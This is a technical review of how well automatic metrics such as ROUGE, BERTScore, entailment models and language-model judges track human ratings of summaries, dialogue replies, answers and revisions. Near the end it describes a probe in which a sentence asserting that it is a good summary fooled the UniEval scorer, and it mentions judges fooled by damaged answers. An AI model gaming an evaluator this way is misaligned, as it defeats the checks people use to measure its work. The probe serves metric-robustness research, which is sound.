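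Comparing T0 with GPT-3 is one way to check this explanation, because T0's training included three of the four datasets that Goyal and colleagues used for the metrics. The table shows T0's score minus GPT-3's.

| Dataset | Part of T0's training | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | MoverScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | yes | +3.8 | +0.001 | +0.022 |
| Daily Mail | yes | +5.9 | +0.004 | +0.042 |
| XSum | yes | +15.2 | +0.027 | +0.143 |
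| Newsroom | no | −0.8 | −0.010 | −0.014 |

T0 trailed on Newsroom, the only dataset for which it had not trained on similar references, and led on the rest. BERTScore and MoverScore show the same reversal, which suggests that they also give higher scores to models that have learned the references' style. But Newsroom differs from the other datasets in other ways, so this one reversal isn't proof.

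A model can also pick up the references' style if its prompt contains some of them. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, gave the same kind of GPT-3 model five XSum articles with their references as examples. Readers' average coherence rating rose from 4.41 to 4.83 out of 5, but the share of summaries they judged faithful to the article fell from 97% to 77%.

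### How much of the problem is poor references?

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues tested ten language models and two fine-tuned systems on 100 articles each from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, with three raters per summary. Giving the models reference summaries as examples lowered faithfulness because the references were often unfaithful. The raters judged only 37% of the XSum references faithful. On CNN/Daily Mail, the references scored 3.20 for coherence and 3.94 for relevance, while GPT-3 without examples scored 4.15 and 4.60.

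These are the system-level correlations between the metrics and the ratings, measured by Kendall's tau:

| Metric | CNN and Daily Mail, relevance | CNN and Daily Mail, faithfulness | XSum, relevance | XSum, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.30 | −0.27 |
| METEOR | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.38 | −0.22 |
| BERTScore | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.30 | −0.23 |

On XSum, systems with higher scores tended to produce less faithful summaries. A metric that compares meanings can't fix this, because a faithful summary differs in meaning from a reference that contains errors. The metrics did much better on CNN/Daily Mail, where the references were less flawed. BERTScore's results were nearly the same as ROUGE-L's throughout.

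Even on CNN and Daily Mail, ROUGE-L scored the fine-tuned systems above prompted language models that readers rated equally highly. Among the prompted models, a ROUGE-L lead of more than 0.05 (5 points out of 100) usually corresponded to a better human rating. This fits the argument by Papineni and colleagues that penalties for wording cancel out when systems depart from the references to a similar degree. ROUGE-L can therefore be useful for comparing two prompted models but misleading for comparing a prompted model with a fine-tuned system.

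To get better references, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues hired six freelance writers to summarize 50 articles from each collection, with three writers per article. On XSum, ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness improved substantially when the freelancers' summaries replaced the original references. The systems' summaries were the same in both comparisons, so their wording can't have been the only cause of the weaker correlation with the original references.

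The freelancers also reworded the articles more than GPT-3 did. About 92% of the words in GPT-3's summaries came from the article, compared with 81% for the freelancers. Copied passages averaged 12.1 words in GPT-3's summaries and 2.1 words in the freelancers'. Readers who compared the summaries without knowing who wrote them liked both sets equally overall, though individual readers had consistent preferences. A model's summary may therefore score low against such a reference because the person paraphrased the article while the model copied from it.

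Readers' ratings of the GUMSum summaries in *References Matter* suggest that models write as well as people do. If so, even good references are a poor standard for judging model output.

### Conversations with human ratings

Later studies extend the comparison beyond news, and the results vary by task. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared 14 metrics with human judgments on seven datasets. ROUGE-L reached a correlation (tau) of 0.55 on SummEval's news summaries, but word-overlap metrics did very poorly on long documents. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) reviews studies in which models describe computer code. In one of them, BLEU and METEOR agreed with human ratings better than ROUGE-L did, while in others all three agreed poorly. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports weak correlations between ROUGE-L and people's rankings of chatbot replies, some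 of them in the wrong direction.

The largest recent test with human ratings, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), also concerns conversation. Professional scriptwriters wrote hundreds of dialogues on matters such as choosing a phone or fixing a printer. At each turn, nine language models, including GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3, wrote the next reply without seeing the scripted one. Five people then rated, from 1 to 5, how closely each reply matched the scripted one in content. The full collection has 30,715 sets of ratings, and the metric comparison covers 4,777 utterances.

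The table shows each metric's correlation with the content ratings. The last two columns give results from smaller checks on existing conversations, for which GPT-4o wrote the candidate replies.

| Metric | Scripted dialogues | LLM Arena | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Cosine similarity of whole-message embeddings | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
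| Language model as judge, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Language model as judge, yes or no with explanation | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Language model as judge, 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

On the scripted dialogues, ROUGE-1 accounts for about 12% of the variation in the ratings, BERTScore for about 16%, and comparing one vector for each whole message for 34%. On LLM Arena, ROUGE-1 does better than both embedding-based metrics. The references there are replies by other language models that people had preferred, and models tend to word things alike, so shared words may be a better sign of shared content when a model wrote both texts. A metric that works well against references written by models might not work as well against references written by people.

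The raters often disagreed, which limits how high any correlation can be. Their average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.33, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

The language-model judges look weak, but the comparison may be unfair. Subasic and colleagues describe their judges as reference-free, and a judge that doesn't see the scripted reply can hardly estimate how closely another reply matches it. The study also used different correlation formulas for numerical, yes-or-no and categorical scores, so small differences between rows mean little.

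The content ratings in this study measure how closely a reply matches the scripted one, not how good it is. In one example, a user asks how to check whether a printer is the default. The scripted reply names the settings menu on Windows and Mac. The model's reply names the same menus, explains what to look for there and suggests restarting the printer. One rater gave it 3 out of 5 for matching content but also marked it as a reasonable reply. A middling metric score would be consistent with that content rating, although the user might find the longer reply more helpful.

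### Correct answers that look wrong because of their length

Unfair scores are easier to spot on factual questions, because an answer is usually right or wrong. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) examined seven automatic methods of marking answers, using four models and four question sets. Four people also judged each of 450 answers.

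Some studies use a ROUGE-L threshold, often an F1 of 0.5, to decide whether an answer is correct. For example, a question might ask for the capital of France, with the single word "Paris" as the reference.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It is Paris | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.17 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Paris, Lyon or Marseille | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |
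| London | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the full sentence counts as wrong although it is correct and contains the reference's exact word. A threshold low enough to accept it would also accept the answer that names three cities. ROUGE-L recall gives a full score to every answer that contains "Paris", so extra length doesn't lower the score, but a model could raise its score by listing several guesses.

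Santilli and colleagues found this dependence on length in real answers, and the best threshold varied between question sets. Most of the commonly used word-overlap and embedding-based metrics agreed poorly with the human judges. Language models used as judges agreed best, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which accepts an answer only if it contains all the reference's words in order.

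ROUGE and embedding-based metrics tend to mark long answers wrong, which can distort other research. Santilli and colleagues studied methods that estimate how uncertain a model is about its answer. A good method should assign more uncertainty to wrong answers. When they used ROUGE or an embedding-based metric to identify wrong answers, treating longer answers as more uncertain performed competitively. When they used a language model instead, that approach came last. Its apparent success came largely from the metrics' bias against long answers.

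In these cases, the metrics clearly score good answers too low because the answers contain extra words, not because they use different ones. Replacing ROUGE with BERTScore wouldn't necessarily help, since extra words also lower BERTScore's precision.

### High similarity without the same content

A wide gap between word overlap and embedding similarity can look like evidence of paraphrasing. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) interpreted it that way in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, which tested four open models on 11,515 AskReddit questions posted in September 2025. The models answered each question in under 50 words. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four, also wrote the reference answers by summarizing the Reddit replies.

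| Model | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore F1 | MoverScore | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.2 | 20.0 | 84.8 | 53.4 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6 | 18.8 | 84.0 | 52.7 | 99.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.7 | 14.3 | 83.3 | 51.8 | 99.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.6 | 9.1 | 83.3 | 50.9 | 99.2 |

The last column compares one average vector for the whole answer with one for the whole reference. Krishnappa and colleagues took cosine similarity over 99% and BLEU-1 under 8% to mean that the models preserved the references' meaning in other words.

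The average cosine similarity of 99.5% can't show that the answers had the same content as the references, because one of the paper's own examples scored that high with different content. For a question about the strangest unsolved mystery, Gemma 2 answered with the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The reference mentions the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote, but not Earhart, and the similarity was 99.52%. For a question about common words at work, GPT-OSS produced a bare list beginning "Hello, thanks, please", while the reference describes the kinds of replies people gave. That pair scored 97.95%.

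BERTScore, which the study computed with RoBERTa-large, gives a different result. If the baseline for the default settings applies, the four models' scores rescale to between 0.02 and 0.11, so the answers were barely closer to their references than random sentences are to each other.

The study also used a model that classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Only 3% to 9% of the answers followed from their references, and 4% to 7% contradicted them. Between 86% and 89% of the answers from three of the models, and 90% from Llama, did neither. Paraphrases should follow from each other, so this result is consistent with answers that cover the same topic as their references but say different things.

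The models' answers were likely to differ from the references because the references summarize a range of opinions, often in phrases such as "replies highlighted varied preferences", whereas the models had to give one direct answer. The answers received only automatic scores, and nobody rated their quality. Many may have been good answers, but low overlap with these references is not evidence for or against that.

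### Five models on 35,621 scientific abstracts

The scientific summaries that Lyu and Ke studied, which they call BiomedTLDR, avoid one of these problems because researchers wrote the references. The last row of the table shows how human summaries score against other human summaries of the same paper.

| Writer | Average words | ROUGE-1 | METEOR | BERTScore | MoverScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
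| Gemma 3 | 29 | 0.263 | 0.222 | 0.882 | 0.566 |
| Llama 4 | 43 | 0.246 | 0.209 | 0.877 | 0.559 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 0.238 | 0.249 | 0.872 | 0.556 |
| gpt-oss | 62 | 0.223 | 0.226 | 0.859 | 0.549 |
| Qwen3 | 153 | 0.227 | 0.213 | 0.870 | 0.558 |
| Humans | 25 | 0.273 | 0.216 | 0.882 | 0.564 |

Gemma 3's ROUGE-1 of 0.263 is only 0.01 below the score that the researchers' summaries got when compared with each other. The gap is even smaller on BERTScore and MoverScore. These comparisons are approximate because the human scores cover only papers with more than one human summary, while the models' scores cover the whole test set.

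Output length explains much of how the models rank. ROUGE-1 falls as average length rises, except that Qwen3, which has the longest average, scores slightly above gpt-oss, which has the second longest. BERTScore follows the same pattern. A few extremely long outputs inflate Qwen3's average length, which may be why its scores aren't the lowest.

METEOR ranks the models differently and puts DeepSeek-R1 first, well ahead of the humans. Lyu and Ke take high METEOR and MoverScore results as signs that models such as Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 found the information that experts consider important. Length could equally well explain DeepSeek-R1's METEOR score, because its summaries were more than twice as long as the researchers' and METEOR's weight on recall favors long candidates. DeepSeek-R1 scored below the humans on MoverScore.

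Rewording is a poor explanation for the models' lower ROUGE scores, because all five models used fewer words from outside the abstract than the researchers did. Models that reworded the abstract more also didn't consistently score lower. Llama 4 had the largest share of new words and the second-highest ROUGE-1 of the five. The share of words not found in the abstract doesn't measure distance from the reference, so ROUGE probably still penalized some synonyms unfairly, by an unknown amount.

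The study has no human ratings of quality, so we can't tell whether the gpt-oss summaries deserved to score 0.04 lower than Gemma 3's on ROUGE-1. Readers might have found them worse, for example because they were too long for a very short summary. If readers had found them just as good, the lower score would be unfair, perhaps because of their length.

### Which patterns of scores indicate understatement

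A low ROUGE score combined with a favorable human rating shows that the metric has undervalued a text. To attribute this to rewording, a researcher also has to rule out differences in content, length and reference style. The same scores often have several possible causes:

| Pattern | What else could cause it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Low ROUGE, high raw BERTScore or cosine similarity | Different content on the same topic | Score answers paired with the wrong references |
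| Low F1, but recall well above precision | Extra words or extra facts | Compare candidates of equal length |
| Low ROUGE, many words from outside the source | Errors or invented facts | Have readers check the facts against the source |
| Readers prefer the candidate, but every metric ranks it lower | A poor reference, or one in a style that the other system learned | Use better references from several writers |
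| Equal content ratings and lengths, but lower ROUGE for the text further from the reference's wording | Noise in the ratings | Repeat the comparison on many texts |

Only the last pattern is strong evidence of understatement. The case is stronger if an embedding-based metric also gives the two texts similar scores, because this suggests the gap comes from exact word matching. But the embedding-based score can't replace the human ratings, because two texts can both be wrong and still receive similar scores.

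The second pattern appears in *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025), where GPT-4o's summaries of SummEval articles had a BERTScore precision of 0.34, recall of 0.59 and F1 of 0.41 against eleven human references. The paper attributes the low score to paraphrasing. However, replacing words one for one should lower precision and recall by similar amounts, since neither the new word nor the original has a close match in the other text. Precision falls much further than recall when a summary contains material that the reference lacks. The study's summary lengths were set at 80 and 120 tokens, while SummEval's human summaries average 43 words and punctuation marks, so length could explain the score at least as well. The evidence that the summaries were good came from GPT-4, not from human readers.

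The preference for GPT-3 in the study by Goyal and colleagues belongs to the fourth pattern. It is good evidence that the metrics undervalued GPT-3's summaries, but it doesn't show how much their wording lowered their scores, because GPT-3 also chose different facts, wrote longer sentences and wasn't trained on the references' style.

Subasic and colleagues have suitable material for a more direct test. To check their raters, they had GPT-4o rephrase the scripted replies, and these rephrasings received the highest human ratings of any candidates. A researcher could select the rephrasings with top marks for content and a length close to the original's, then see how ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore change as the wording moves further from the script. Any drop in the scores would be a fairly clean estimate of how much rewording alone lowers them.

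## Errors that embedding scores miss, and the checks used beside them

An embedding-based metric can give a high score to a text that contradicts its reference. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors even if they are opposites, such as "hot" and "cold". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives this as the reason why "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity.

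BERTScore's averaging adds to the problem. Suppose the four words these sentences share have a similarity of 0.95, and "do" and "not" each find a best match of 0.7. Recall is 0.95, precision is (4 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.7) / 6 = 0.87, and F1 is 0.91. The word "not" reverses the meaning, but it is only one of the six words averaged in precision and isn't counted in recall. A paraphrase that replaces every word loses a little similarity on each one, so it can easily score lower.

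### Small edits that change the meaning

Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *FinNuE* a BERTScore of 0.97 for two sentences that differ only in whether a company's revenue rose by 2% or 20%. The score was 0.976 for increases of 4% and 40%, but only 0.964 for 3.56% and 4%, which are much closer. BERT splits "3.56" into three tokens, while "4" and "40" are single tokens that can match each other.

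Huang and colleagues changed the numbers in thousands of sentences from company filings, news and social media. Among altered versions of the same sentence, BERTScore scored the one with the closest number above the one with the most distant number 92% of the time when the changes were random, and 83% when they followed rules such as adding a digit. BERTScore therefore does respond to the size of a change. When changes were compared across different sentences, accuracy fell to 67% for random changes and 48% for rule-based ones, where guessing gives 50%. That test may be too strict because it ranks changes by absolute difference, so changing 1,000 to 1,010 counts as a bigger error than changing 2 to 9.

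Embedding scores can also be too low for text with the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore didn't treat "5ft 11in" and "1.80 metres" as the same height, so a candidate text can score lower for a correct conversion. Newer embedding models have a similar problem. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), similarity followed how numbers were written more closely than their size for 19 of 24 models.

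Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, tested legal text. The test consists of 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec laws, such as replacing *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"). Each edit changes the sentence's legal effect but leaves nearly all its words in place. Baral compared the drop in each metric's score with the drop for an unrelated sentence:

share of range = (identical − edited) / (identical − unrelated)

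A metric that treats the edited sentence like an unrelated one gets 1, and a metric that ignores the edit gets 0.

| Method | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Language model as judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Share of words in common | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| BERTScore with FlauBERT | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.393 | 0.035 |
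| BERTScore with CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |

The edits changed the scores from both versions of BERTScore less than they changed a simple count of shared words. The words "must" and "may" have similar embeddings, but a word count treats them as completely different.

Swapping the insurer and the insured, which changes who owes what to whom, was harder to detect than removing a negation or multiplying an amount by ten. Averaged over 13 scoring methods, the swap shifted scores by only 0.035 of the range, compared with 0.333 for the negation and 0.256 for the amount, though there were only 14 swaps. In its developers' own test, BERTScore handled swapped words much better than ROUGE-L and METEOR, but still made many errors.

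All the embedding-based metrics scored the identical sentence above the edited one every time, so whether a metric passes a test depends on how large a drop the test requires. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) inserted errors into human-written text and passed a metric if its average score kept falling as the errors increased. They do not list negation among the errors on which BERTScore fails.

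*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) argues that many tests exaggerate embeddings' weakness on negation because they compare a one-word negation with a much larger rewording. In such comparisons, reversing a statement appeared to move the embedding less than restating it in all 180 cases. With edits of matched size, reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The vectors evidently carry information about negation, but a metric can't control the size of the edits it scores, and a good paraphrase may change most of a sentence while a serious error changes one word. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about funding that "may be available" and "may very well be available" had a whole-sentence embedding similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

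Further training can reduce some of these errors. Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, trained BLEURT on negated sentences. The new version did far better on negation and about as well as before on other errors. *Focus On Facts* (2026) trained an embedding model to ignore style and respond to changes in facts, with less success. In most of its tests, a false text with similar wording still ranked above the true one, and shared names could outweigh an error in how the named people or things were related.

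### Wrong text worded like the reference

*A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) comes close to testing for understatement directly. The paper uses German sentences with three English translations: a machine translation with errors, the same translation with those errors corrected by a person, and a separate human translation. It tests whether BERTScore gives a correct translation a higher score than the faulty one.

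The easy version used the separate human translation as the reference and compared the scores of the corrected and faulty texts. The hard version used the corrected text as the reference, so the faulty text shared most of the reference's wording, while the correct candidate, the human translation, did not.

| Error in the machine translation | Accuracy, easy version | Accuracy, hard version |
|---|---|---|
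| Wrong word | 98% | 46% |
| Missing word | 97% | 46% |
| Wrong word order | 97% | 44% |
| Wrong word form | 100% | 50% |
| Untranslated word | 100% | 73% |

In the hard version, BERTScore scored the faulty translation at least as high as the correct one about half the time or more for most kinds of error. BLEU did much worse, with accuracy below 50% in the easy version and below 13% in the hard one. Embeddings therefore reduced the penalty for different wording without removing it. The test counts every error, even a wrong word ending, as making a translation worse, though readers might sometimes have preferred the faulty text.

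Hanna and Bojar also used a set of sentences written to test particular points of grammar. BERTScore scored the correct translation highest 75.5% of the time. BLEU did so 36.2% of the time, which is about as often as guessing would. BERTScore made no mistakes on ambiguous words but got only 43% right on function words. For example, if the reference is "You're crazy, aren't you?", a metric should prefer "You're crazy, right?" to "You're crazy, or?" The categories are small, so their percentages are rough.

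### Limits shared with ROUGE

ROUGE and the embedding-based metrics compare a candidate with a reference, so they all penalize correct content that the reference lacks. They can also miss the same errors. When He and colleagues cut off the ends of news summaries, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BERTScore F1 did not fall steadily. BERTScore recall fell, but precision rose and offset the drop, probably because people's summaries of an article have more in common at the start than at the end. He and colleagues recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together or giving recall more weight.

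ROUGE does not share BERTScore's input limit. With the default model, a contradiction after the first 510 tokens costs a candidate nothing.

#### Shared information or a shared topic

Two texts can share many words without making the same claim. For example, the reference "Police killed the gunman outside the bank" and the candidate "The gunman robbed the bank before police arrived" have a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.67 because they mention the same people and place, but they report different events.

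Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, examined which words ROUGE-1 and BERTScore match in summaries from a 2008 evaluation. Experts had marked every phrase in these summaries that expressed the same information as a phrase in a reference. On average, only 25% of the ROUGE-1 score and 15% of BERTScore came from matches between phrases with the same information.

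Deutsch and Roth also sorted the matches by grammar. Words that indicate the topic, such as nouns and names, accounted for 71% of the ROUGE-1 score and 58% of BERTScore. Matches of a verb together with its subject or object accounted for 2.2% of ROUGE-1 and 0.9% of BERTScore. They conclude that both metrics largely measure whether two summaries discuss the same topic.

These percentages describe the whole score, but comparing systems depends on the differences between scores. If every summary gets the same credit for "the" and "police", that credit raises every score without changing the ranking. The grammatical test is also strict because it doesn't count information in phrases such as "the Turkish journalist". Still, a version of ROUGE that counted only noun phrases correlated with human ratings of whole systems almost as well as full ROUGE did (0.79 versus 0.80). A metric can evidently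 reach a high correlation on this dataset by matching topics.

Deutsch and Roth then compared other metrics with ROUGE-1 and with a human score for shared information. These are correlations across individual summaries:

| Metric | With ROUGE-1 | With the human score |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| METEOR | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| MoverScore | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| BERTScore | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| PyrEval, an automatic count of shared information | 0.47 | 0.35 |

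Every metric in the table agreed more with ROUGE-1 than with the experts' scores. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because human scores contain noise that automatic scores don't. But if BERTScore and ROUGE both score one system higher, the second result adds little evidence, since both may be rewarding the same shared topic words or penalizing the same missing content.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers can run it in both directions. If the candidate doesn't follow from the reference, it may contain something new or false. If the reference doesn't follow from the candidate, the candidate may have left something out. Baral used the lower of the two entailment probabilities as the score.

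This score reacted most strongly to the legal edits, but it agreed only moderately with people on ordinary rewriting. Five law students had rated 297 insurance clauses that GPT-4 had simplified, judging how well each kept its legal meaning. The correlation for a single student comes from all 297 clauses, and the others come from test sets of 89:

| Method | Correlation with the average rating |
|---|---|
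| Language model as judge | 0.755 |
| Difference in length | 0.641 |
| One student, compared with the other four | 0.597 |
| BERTScore with FlauBERT | 0.482 |
| Entailment model, both directions | 0.395 |
| BERTScore with CamemBERTv2 | 0.291 |

How much a clause had been shortened correlated more strongly with the students' ratings than BERTScore or entailment scores did. The students deducted a point for each error, and omissions were the most common error, so shortened clauses tended to get lower ratings. A high correlation with these ratings is therefore weak evidence that a method measures meaning. The link between length and ratings also helps explain why the entailment model ranked in the lower half of the table even though it detected reversed meanings so well.

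Entailment models have other weaknesses. The one Baral used assigned an average entailment probability of only 0.78 to sentences paired with themselves, although every sentence entails itself. Its training data also included many contrasts like those in the edits, such as negations and opposites, so it may have detected the type of edit without detecting its legal consequence. Baral didn't include harmless paraphrases as a control, so the results don't show how often the model rejects good rewordings.

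### Coverage of facts

A fact-coverage check divides the reference into short statements and measures the share that the candidate also expresses. The reference "Police killed the gunman, and two officers were hurt" contains two facts. The candidate "Officers shot the attacker dead" expresses only the first, so it scores 0.5. Its different wording does not lower the score.

*Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric* proposes scoring a candidate with questions drawn from the reference. One program writes questions with known answers, such as "How many officers were hurt?", and another tries to answer them from the candidate. The score is based on how many answers are right.

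Fact coverage is a standard for testing other metrics when people do the matching. In the study of citation paragraphs, BERTScore's correlation with coverage was only 0.25. Automating the matching is harder. PyrEval automates it, but its correlation with the experts' count was just 0.35, well below that of ROUGE-1. The facet-based metric for scientific abstracts suggests that language models may now do better.

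Coverage is a form of recall, so it favors long candidates, and invented statements don't lower the score unless a second check compares the candidate's facts with the source. The score also depends on how finely someone divides the text into facts. If "two officers were hurt" becomes two facts, one about the injuries and one about the number, a candidate that says "three officers were hurt" gets half credit instead of none. Omissions and errors in the reference also carry over into the score.

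### Language models as judges

A judge model receives the candidate, a list of criteria, and usually the source, the reference or both. It returns a score or a choice between two candidates, often with an explanation. In Baral's test on simplified clauses, the judge's scores correlated most strongly with the students' average rating. Yet the judge gave clauses whose legal meaning had been changed an average of 6.69 out of 10. The score was 4.72 when "must" was replaced with "may", but 8.02 when "may" was replaced with "must".

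Part of this leniency came from the instructions, which were to deduct one point per error, as the students had done. A clause that reversed the law could therefore lower the score very little. With simpler instructions, the judge's reaction to the edits rose from 0.421 to 0.687 of its range. A study that reports a judge's score without the prompt omits something that can change the result substantially.

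Language models used as judges vary widely in how well they agree with people. In *Do Large Language Models understand how to be judges?*, Donati, Savino and Torroni had 24 models rate 50 summaries of Italian news on five criteria and compared the ratings with one expert's. They report correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 for some criteria, such as relevance. Across all criteria, however, the best model, o4-mini, reached 0.277, and 18 of the 24 had correlations not significantly different from zero. Most models rated the summaries higher than the expert did, especially for fluency and coherence. The models are older than today's best ones, and a single expert is a weak standard, so these figures are more useful as a warning than as an estimate for current judges.

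*YESciEval* calls this tendency "optimism bias". It tested judges by damaging answers to scientific questions in known ways, for example by adding a sentence about Olympic basketball to an answer about nitrogen in the Pacific Ocean. Open-weight judges were unexpectedly easy to fool. The paper proposes training them further on damaged answers.

Metrics built on a language model can also favor text from models in the same family. He et al. found this in metrics that score a text by its probability under a language model. Metrics based on BART gave higher scores to BART's summaries, and metrics based on T5 gave higher scores to T5's. Scoring with a model from a different family than the models being evaluated, or with several models, reduces the risk.

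### A test on revised scientific paragraphs

Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods in *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision*, using a task where a good candidate has to change its source. They took 258 paragraphs that scientists had revised in their own papers and reported results for 516 pairs of a paragraph and an instruction, such as making the text more concise. Six language models revised each paragraph, and the scientists' own revision was the reference. Ten researchers compared 1,548 pairs of model revisions.

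The similarity metrics gave their best scores to the original paragraph with no changes at all:

| Text | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraph, unchanged | 78.3 | 83.8 | 95.95 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5 | 72.7 | 94.80 |
| GPT-4o | 68.2 | 69.9 | 94.45 |
| CoEdIT-XL, trained for editing | 67.5 | 66.7 | 93.90 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.6 | 67.2 | 93.90 |

The scientists had kept much of their original wording, so an unedited copy of the original matched the reference better than any real revision did. People preferred GPT-4o's revision in 58% of its comparisons and Llama 3 70B's in 54%. CoEdIT-XL often made only minor corrections, and people ranked it last, although its ROUGE-L was higher than Llama's.

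Using BERTScore did little to avoid this error. Its correlation with ROUGE-L was 0.79, and both gave lower scores to revisions that differed more from the original. The next table shows how often each method agreed with people about which of two revisions was better or whether they were tied. ParaPLUIE uses a small language model to estimate whether two texts are paraphrases, and GLEU is a word-overlap metric that also takes the original text into account.

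| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Judge models choosing between two revisions | 56% |
| ParaPLUIE | 55% |
| GLEU | 50% |
| BERTScore | 45% |
| Judge models scoring each revision separately | 44% |
| ROUGE-L | 41% |
| Random choice | 33% |

None of these figures is high, partly because the choice was subjective. The researchers themselves had only fair agreement on which revision they preferred (Cohen's kappa of 0.33).

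The judges were most useful when only one of two revisions had followed the instruction. In those cases, judges choosing between the two agreed with people 82% of the time. When both had followed it but only one was acceptable, the similarity metrics did better than the judges, possibly because the reference showed what the author wanted. When both were acceptable, no method did well.

Giving the judges the reference made little difference. Agreement went from 56.4% to 56.3% for judges that chose between revisions and from 43.6% to 45.7% for judges that scored them separately. The judges may have relied mainly on the instruction and the original paragraph. The reference could matter much more for factual questions, where it contains the right answer.

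### The case for keeping ROUGE

ROUGE needs very little computing power and doesn't require a graphics processor. In tests by Jourdan and colleagues, ParaPLUIE took 11 minutes to process the dataset and a small judge model took 82 minutes on the same type of graphics processor. ROUGE also gives the same score every time if the software and settings stay the same, whereas a company can change or withdraw a judge model. Researchers can compare ROUGE results with two decades of published scores and see exactly which words matched.

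ROUGE can also expose text that a more advanced metric scores too highly. Tianxing He and colleagues tested UniEval, which scores a summary using a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about it. Instead of a summary, they submitted a sentence saying that yes, this was a coherent, consistent and relevant summary. UniEval gave the sentence 0.905, compared with 0.864 for human-written summaries. The sentence's ROUGE-L score was 0.126, compared with 0.286 for the human-written summaries.

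These advantages of ROUGE are smaller than they look. Papers often report ROUGE scores without the settings needed to reproduce them, and old scores come largely from systems that copied sentences or learned the references' style. Comparing a new language model with those systems can therefore penalize it for rewording, which is the error the researcher wants to avoid. A low ROUGE score can indicate either a fake summary or a good paraphrase, so someone still has to read the text.

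He et al. recommend combining metrics so that one catches errors another misses. BERTScore complements ROUGE poorly because both compare the candidate with the same reference, their scores correlate strongly, and they can both miss a truncated summary. An entailment model adds more when the main risk is a reversed claim, as does a judge model when the candidate has to follow an instruction.
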